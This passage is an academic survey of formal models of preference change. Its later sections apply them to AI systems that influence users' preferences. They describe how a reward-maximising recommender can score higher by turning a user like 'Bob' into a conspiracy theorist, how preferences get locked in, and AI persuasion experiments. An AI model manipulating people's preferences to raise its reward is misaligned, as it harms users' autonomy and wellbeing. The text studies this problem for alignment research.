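Grüne-Yanoff considers only changes that begin with a single preference and involve no change in belief. He admits that this restriction mostly disadvantages Bradley's model, which was designed for richer inputs. He proposes adding a step that settles the new ranking before Bradley's rule is applied. Suppose the diner's office picks a restaurant at random, with a 0.2 chance of Afghan, 0.3 of Bangladeshi and 0.5 of Chinese. At her old values the dinner is worth 1.7. If she adopts the ranking C-A-B and assigns the restaurants values of 3, 2 and 1 in that order, Bradley's rule raises the dinner's value by 0.5 to 2.2. But she could also reach C-A-B by raising Chinese food to 4 and leaving the others unchanged, which would make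 the dinner worth 3.2. So even the combined model requires her to specify how much she now likes Chinese food.

### Should preferences change as little as possible?

The case against C-B-A rests on conservatism. In Grüne-Yanoff's version, a person may keep a preference that is consistent with her others until her reasons against it are at least as good as her reasons for it. He defends this in three ways. First, it takes effort to work out which preferences to change and then to change them, which can be very hard with appetites and addictions. Second, preferences store the results of past reasoning. Someone may prefer her bank because she once spent an afternoon comparing banks, even if she has forgotten her reasons for choosing it. Third, people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans, and some preferences are part of who they are.

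David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli, in a short 2024 book also called *Preference Change*, point out that these arguments make most sense if preferences are real mental states. If a preference is only a summary of what someone chooses, it is unclear how it could store reasoning or be difficult to give up.

The arguments are also weaker when two alternatives are alike, as the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are if both have Pakistani chefs. Grüne-Yanoff replies that once the diner prefers C to A, this likeness counts against her old preference for B over C, so conservatism is no longer a reason to keep it. This reply saves the principle, but it also shows that the arguments have little to do with counting pairs. If the diner no longer likes the chefs' style of cooking, her liking for the Bangladeshi restaurant will probably fade by itself, and keeping it would take effort. Stored reasoning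 is a reason to keep B above C if she has forgotten why she put it there, but not if she remembers that it was for the spices she has just tired of, because then she knows that the reasoning is out of date. Her identity and long-term plans hardly depend on where she has dinner, though they may well depend on her preference for one career over another. The arguments therefore support giving up the preferences whose loss does the least harm, which need not mean giving up the fewest.

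### Suggestions, commands and priorities

The dynamic logics in van Benthem's chapter, *For better or for worse*, use a fixed rule for each kind of event to reorder the possible situations, instead of searching for the closest ranking. *Preference Logic* (2025), Fenrong Liu and Leon van der Torre's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two such rules. Suggesting φ deletes every comparison that ranks a situation without φ at least as high as one with φ. A "radical upgrade" is stronger. It puts every situation with φ above every situation without it and keeps the old order within each group.

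Suppose a traveller ranks her holidays, from best to worst, as flying to the beach, taking the train to the beach, flying to a city and taking the train to a city. A friend suggests the train. She no longer prefers either flight to a train journey, but she still prefers the beach by train to the city by plane, because that comparison already favoured the train. If she instead treats the friend's words as a command and makes a radical upgrade, her ranking becomes beach by train, city by train, beach by plane, city by plane. The logic writes "after φ is suggested, ψ holds" as [♯φ]ψ. Any such statement can be rewritten, using the logic's axioms, as one about the ranking before the suggestion.

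This approach avoids the diner's tie. Upgrading "I eat Chinese food" gives C-A-B, and upgrading "I do not eat Afghan food" gives B-C-A, so the two rankings result from different events. But an upgrade can change more than the new preference requires. If the diner had ranked an Ethiopian restaurant above the Afghan one, upgrading "I eat Chinese food" would put the Chinese restaurant above both.

De Jongh and Liu, in *Preference, priorities and belief* (2009), start from the reasons for a preference. A house buyer might list low cost, high quality and a good neighbourhood, in that order of importance. She compares two houses on cost first, and considers quality only if they tie on cost. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic, a woman cares more about price than neighbourhood. She believes one flat is cheap but in a bad area. She believes another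 is in a good area, but she does not know its price. She prefers the cheap one. When she learns that the other is also cheap, she prefers it instead, although her priorities have not changed.

Researchers disagree about how beliefs should affect preferences. The same entry describes a postulate by Jérôme Lang and van der Torre that learning something one already expected should not change a preference. Jeffrey's model violates it. The trip is worth 10 if sun is certain but only 7 if the chance of sun is 0.8, so someone who values staying at home at 8 stays at home at that chance, even though she expects sun. If she then learns that sun is certain, she goes. The postulate suits models in which a person takes for granted whatever she expects, but not models with degrees of belief.

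A list of priorities also contains information that a ranking lacks. Suppose one buyer ranks a set of houses by price and then neighbourhood, and another ranks them by price alone. All the cheap houses happen to be in good neighbourhoods, and the two rankings are identical. If both buyers stop caring about price, the first buyer's ranking stays the same, while the second becomes indifferent between all the houses. A rule that took only their old rankings as input could not give both results.

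In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), Dietrich and List show that de Jongh and Liu's lists are a special case of their own model of salient properties. A list of separate merits cannot represent someone who likes turmeric in soup but not in fish, because turmeric would be a merit in every dish. Dietrich and List rank combinations of properties, so they can represent her. They explain preference change by changes in salience and hold the ranking of combinations fixed, whereas for de Jongh and Liu the list has to change. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a fixed ranking rules out too many preference changes. If a student's ranking always places mathematical courses below others, no change in salience could make her enthusiastic about mathematics.

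### Deciding what to give up

In a 2015 article, also called *Preference Change*, Anaïs Cadilhac and three co-authors pointed out that someone who has never heard of turmeric cannot have a preference about it. They objected that many models need a complete list of outcomes in advance, and that Hansson's allows new alternatives but does not represent beliefs. Their own model uses conditional preference networks, which record preferences feature by feature, along with the conditions they depend on. In their example, a woman who prefers fish to soup tastes a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric. Afterwards she prefers soup to fish if there is turmeric, but still prefers fish to soup if there is not.

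Preferences in the networks also change with beliefs. A shopper who prefers driving to taking the bus, but sees that all the car parks are full, will normally come to prefer the bus. Cadilhac and colleagues write "normally" because she may decide that she still prefers the car. They also allow preferences to change without a new belief. A smoker gives up cigarettes for the sake of a quiet life with her friends, and for a while she would still smoke if she could keep that quiet life. Months later she finds smoking unpleasant whatever her friends think.

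When old preferences conflict with a new one, Cadilhac and colleagues change as few preferences as possible. If several repairs are equally small, they first give up preferences that depend on others. This tie-break does not help the diner, because none of her preferences depends on another. Their method then keeps only what the two smallest repairs have in common, which leaves her with only "C is better than A". Hansson's revision preserves more, since the diner still holds that the Bangladeshi restaurant is either better than both the others or worse than both.

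Haret and Wallner prove that no measure of distance can break the tie if it is the same in both directions and ignores what the alternatives are called. Relabelling A as C, B as A, and C as B turns the pair of rankings A-B-C and B-C-A into C-A-B and A-B-C. The distance between the two rankings must stay the same, so B-C-A and C-A-B are equally far from the diner's old ranking, A-B-C. Any tie-breaker has to come from information about the particular restaurants or about how firmly she holds each preference.

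This is why Haret and Wallner rank the old comparisons by how reluctantly the person would give them up. They also prove that any revision method that always returns a single ranking and meets their four postulates is equivalent to restoring old comparisons in some such order. An observer can therefore work out the order from the person's revisions. Suppose someone ranks four films A, B, C, D, then reports that D is better than A and that B is still better than C. She cannot keep both "A over B" and "C over D", because together with her report they would form a cycle. If her new ranking is D, A, B, C, she holds "A over B" more firmly, and if it is B, C, D, A, she holds "C over D" more firmly. An earlier version, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner 2021), also allows her to hold two comparisons equally firmly, in which case she gives up both if she cannot keep both.

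Strohmaier and Messerli replace the order with numbers. In their model a person has a degree of commitment to each preference, and an experience has an intensity as well as a content, such as "C is better than A". The new ranking is the one that fits the content and gives up the least total commitment. Suppose the diner's commitment is 5 to A over B, 2 to B over C, and 3 to A over C. Moving to B-C-A would give up 8, and moving to C-A-B only 5, so she would move to C-A-B, but only if the intensity is greater than 5. A meal with an intensity of 4 would leave her ranking unchanged.

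Only Strohmaier and Messerli's model predicts whether an experience will change someone's preferences at all. They use it to explain why one medical student switches to physics after a patient dies and another, with the same experience and preferences, does not. Commitment differs from strength of desire. Most people would do very little to have 1,010 dollars in the bank instead of 1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

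The difficulty is measuring intensity and commitment on a common scale, as the model requires. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity, but concede that measuring intensity independently of preference change would be a considerable challenge. Until someone does, it is easy to say after the event that the student who switched was less committed. Their model also treats commitment as a property of the person, whereas Hansson's priority index comes with the input. If a wonderful Chinese meal and a terrible Afghan one both have the content "C is better than A", the diner should end up with the same ranking after either. To avoid this, the content of the terrible meal would also have to include "B is better than A".

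### Which model for which problem

The choice depends mostly on what the problem is about and on what the modeller knows about the person beyond her old ranking and new preference.

| Problem | Suitable model | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|
| One new preference in a plain ranking | Hansson's revision | Which alternatives to loosen, if there is a tie |
| Effects of a new taste or a new forecast on uncertain prospects | Bradley's rule | Probabilities and new desirabilities |
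| The effect of a suggestion or a command | Dynamic logic | Which kind of event took place |
| A preference that rests on known reasons | Ranked or salient properties | The properties and their importance |
| Unforeseen options, or preferences with conditions | Conditional preference networks | Which preferences depend on which features |
| A service that has to display one definite order | A ranking of the old comparisons | How reluctantly the user would give up each one |
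| Whether an experience changes anything at all | Commitments | Degrees of commitment and the intensity of the experience |

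## How to judge influence on preferences, including influence by AI systems

The models so far describe how a person's preferences adjust after something changes one of them, but not whether she should welcome, resist or seek such a change. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* addresses this question for people who can foresee the change. The classic case is Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will alter what he wants and takes precautions before he hears it.

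Economists usually represent such a person by what Spohn calls a global decision model, a decision tree in which every point of choice belongs to a separate "agent", a stage of the person with its own probabilities and utilities. Under the rule of sophisticated choice, she works backwards from the ends of the tree. She predicts what her last self will do, then what the self before that will do given this prediction, and so on until she knows which first step is best. Spohn thinks this rule is right in some cases, and that McClennen's resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan, is right in others. He objects that the tree doesn't show which kind of case it is.

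His evidence is pairs of stories that have the same decision tree. Cadilhac and colleagues retell one pair. In the first story, a man is excited tonight about an expensive holiday. He can book it now or sleep on it, and if he sleeps on it there is a 50 per cent chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. In the second, he is at a market, convinced that nothing there is worth the price, even after bargaining. He can ignore the sellers or listen to them, and if he listens there is a 50 per cent chance that they will talk him into buying. It seems wise to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the sellers.

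We cannot reach both verdicts by calculating expected value. Let the outcome he now prefers (taking the holiday, or keeping his money at the market) be worth 1 to him and the other outcome 0. If he acts at once, he gets 1. If he waits or listens, there is an even chance that he will come to want the opposite and choose it. By his present preferences, waiting or listening is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so he should book the holiday and ignore the sellers. By the preferences he has when he finally chooses, he gets 1 whatever he does, so it doesn't matter in either story whether he acts at once. Any other rule that takes only the tree as input will also treat the two stories alike.

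Cadilhac and colleagues reply that the tree puts values on outcomes but not on the kind of agent a person becomes along the way. Many people would like not to be impulsive. In their conditional preference network, a man who wants to act on reason prefers to wait if he currently wants to buy, and prefers not to listen if he currently doesn't. This gives the right answer in both stories, but only because the modeller already knew that tonight's excitement and the sellers' pitch are poor reasons to buy. If the man at the market were a miser who refuses everything out of habit, listening might be reasonable, and the network would need a different entry. The reply does show that the missing information is how each preference came about or would come about.

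### Influence by other people

Unlike the market sellers, who at least argue with their customers, a school cafeteria that puts healthy food first and at eye level changes what students eat without giving them any reason to eat it. Employers get a similar effect by asking staff to commit next year's raise to their pensions, since people give up money more easily before they have it. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, his chapter for the 2009 volume, Bovens (2008) observed that such methods typically work better when people are unaware of them. Someone who learns that she took the carrots because they came first has gained no reason to prefer carrots, and may well choose differently next time. For this reason, he considered nudged choices less than fully autonomous. He still distinguished nudges from subliminal images, which flash past too quickly for anyone to notice, because a watchful student can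 notice the order of the food.

The effect of a nudge on someone depends on why she was not already making the choice it encourages. If she is ignorant, forgetful, weak-willed or too squeamish to think about the matter, as many people are about organ donation, the nudge moves her towards something she wants on the whole. But if she has good grounds for thinking herself an exception to the statistics behind the policy, or if the benefit goes to society at her expense, the nudge moves her against her own view of her interests.

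Bovens also argued that a nudge produces a genuine preference only if the new preference fits the person's other preferences and lasts without the nudge. A committed glutton who picks the salad fails the first condition, and someone who values her health but goes back to ice cream when the display changes fails the second. Bovens applied the same test to the fox with the sour grapes. If the fox starts eating grapes again after someone lowers the vine, his distaste was too short-lived to count as genuine. Neither condition depends on how the preference was produced, so a sufficiently thorough brainwashing would satisfy both.

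People can also try to change their own preferences by thinking about what others want. In Hare's account of moral thinking, a person imagines being in the position of each person her action affects, and forms preferences about what should happen to her in that position. Suppose a driver wants to move a bicycle to make room for his car. The cyclist imagines being the driver, and now prefers that the bicycle be moved if she is ever in his position. Hare held that she must weigh this preference against her wish to leave the bicycle where it is. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz examines the objection that the two preferences don't conflict, because one is about the actual situation and the other about an imagined one. If so, the cyclist can fully understand the driver's wishes and consistently keep her own. Rabinowicz finds problems with a solution he helped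 propose in 1996, and thinks a newer one by Daniel Elstein might be the best available.

### When a system can change how people score it

Whoever designed the cafeteria display meant to change what students eat, but an AI system may change people's preferences without anyone intending it, because the change raises the system's score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formal treatment of this problem, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard framework for training AI systems by reward. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the move. The goal of training is to find the behaviour with the highest total score.

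The reward function R is ordinarily fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and let the system's actions change θ. The same transition can then have two rewards, R_θ(s, a, s′) before the change and R_θ′(s, a, s′) after it.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. At first Bob scores being left alone at 10 and the conspiracy content at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further content at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy depends on the horizon. Over two steps, exposing him yields −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, exposing him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, and converting him remains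 the best policy at every longer horizon. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but a system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

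Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences gives the system no reason to make her easier to please, but it can entrench the preferences she starts with. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep supplying the content, and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. Scoring by initial preferences can even favour changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

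Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encourages influence the person may not want or rules out too much.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours converting Bob at any horizon above two |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favours converting Bob even over a single step |
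| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
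| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step only | Favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

The last objective is the most cautious. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. The system must choose a qualifying policy for which no alternative scores higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. Converting Bob is worse than inaction by his original function, so the system must leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew had proposed a similar condition for nudges, under which the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after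 it.

The same caution looks less attractive in their story about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want the nudge, but once it has energised her she is glad of it and wants more. The numbers in her case are exactly the same as in Bob's, so anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana cannot get both answers from an objective based on the mathematics alone.

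Carroll and colleagues do not cite Spohn, but their argument closely resembles his. In both, a new story reverses the verdict without changing the formal model. Spohn's trees differ in that they contain a chance event and the person himself decides whether to risk the change, while Bob and Diana have no say. Carroll and colleagues also consider a reply like the one Cadilhac and her co-authors made, that the model should include whatever makes the difference to the verdict. They accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but doubt that designers could elicit all of it from people. A social media feed affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and each kind of influence may need a different verdict.

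Some people will also reject the verdict on Diana, since nudging someone who doesn't want it is paternalistic. The mathematics is still inadequate, because if the system should respect Diana's wish to be left alone, the reason is her autonomy, which the numbers don't represent either.

### How the preference came about

Hansson did not write about AI, but his operations can describe Bob's case. Suppose Bob ranks news above sport and sport above conspiracy videos. If his feed stops offering news and sport, he may watch conspiracy videos although his ranking has not changed. In Hansson's terms this is subtraction, and an engineer who saw only the clicks could mistake it for a change of taste. If Bob does come to prefer conspiracy videos to news, revision also moves sport above both or below both, as it did the Bangladeshi restaurant in the diner's ranking.

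The input to the revision is the sentence "conspiracy videos are better than news", whether Bob reached that view after a month of careful reading or a recommender led him to it one clip at a time. The reading and the clips are different primary inputs, but the calculation uses only the secondary input, which is the sentence.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose a test that considers how a preference was formed. They distinguish two kinds of preference about preferences. A meta-preference concerns which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes he had none. A "preference-change preference" concerns how preferences form. A person may approve of her new preferences and still object to how she acquired them. On the account of autonomy they cite, subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot correctly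 understand why they have the resulting preferences, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable.

They draw mostly on behavioural science and do not build on Hansson's logic. Carroll and colleagues cite the 2009 volume, mainly to explain why economists avoided modelling changing preferences, but they do not cite Hansson's 1995 article.

The test can distinguish cases that the mathematics could not. If Diana signed up for the trainer because she wanted it to push her when she was tired, she approved in advance of how it would influence her. Bob, by contrast, never asked anyone to make him a conspiracy theorist. Likewise, the man with the holiday may prefer to form expensive wishes overnight rather than in a burst of excitement.

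Influence can change these meta-preferences too. Bob may come to believe that people ought to form opinions by watching "suppressed" videos, and he would then approve of how his own preferences changed. Counting only the meta-preferences he had before the system reached him would bring back lock-in, because someone brought up to distrust all outside books could then never acceptably learn from one. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a designer would also have to know how strongly people hold each.

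Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn preferences of this kind into limits on what a system may do. They object that the cautious objective of Carroll and co-authors would often recommend inaction, and they regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. Their model gives beliefs and preferences separate variables, where the earlier one put both into θ. It also separates the system's actions from the way designers present them. A system may then pursue its estimate of the person's well-being only within five constraints:

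- It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- She must not regret the outcome too much when she looks back.
- Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs must not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint does little for Bob, because a contented conspiracy theorist has no regrets. The fourth helps more if the videos contain falsehoods, but only because the model separates beliefs from preferences. The third depends heavily on how distance is measured. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at every step, and set a budget for the total. A change of 0.1 that lasts ten steps therefore uses as much of the budget as a change of 1 that lasts one step.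 A good teacher, whose influence lasts, would use up the budget faster than a salesman whose influence wears off overnight, unless the baseline already included good teaching. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget open, and say that each choice involves a value judgement.

### What models and experiments show about AI influence

An assistant could hold people's values in place without manipulating anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it by a fraction λ of the difference at every step. The user's values in turn move towards M by a fraction α of the difference, and towards E, the values that suit current conditions, by a fraction w of that difference.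 Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, the equations imply that the user eventually trails behind by

E − V = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

With v at 0.01 and w at 0.1, a user without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α at 0.2 that learns slowly, with λ at 0.05, increases the gap to 0.5, because it keeps pulling the user back toward her earlier preferences. If the assistant learns ten times faster, the gap is 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt over time, though they do not claim that fitting in with current conditions is always morally right. Their result comes from equations and simulations, so it shows how lock-in could arise but not how often it does.

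Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments on persuasion as evidence that AI systems influence people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4, and compared their agreement with a proposition before and after. Some opponents received basic demographic information about the participant. Tomašev and colleagues report that GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding comparisons in which the two were equally persuasive. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it briefly with an AI system. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

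The second experiment reverses Bob's story, and its effect at least partly meets Bovens's condition that a change should last without further nudging. But it measured belief in a factual claim, so it gives no direct evidence about values. The debate topics in the first experiment included whether pupils should have to wear school uniforms. A participant who came to favour uniforms might have learned that they reduce bullying, or might have begun to care more about discipline. As with the cancelled trip, telling these apart requires a further question. Researchers would have to ask her, before and after the debate, whether she would want uniforms even if they made no difference to bullying.
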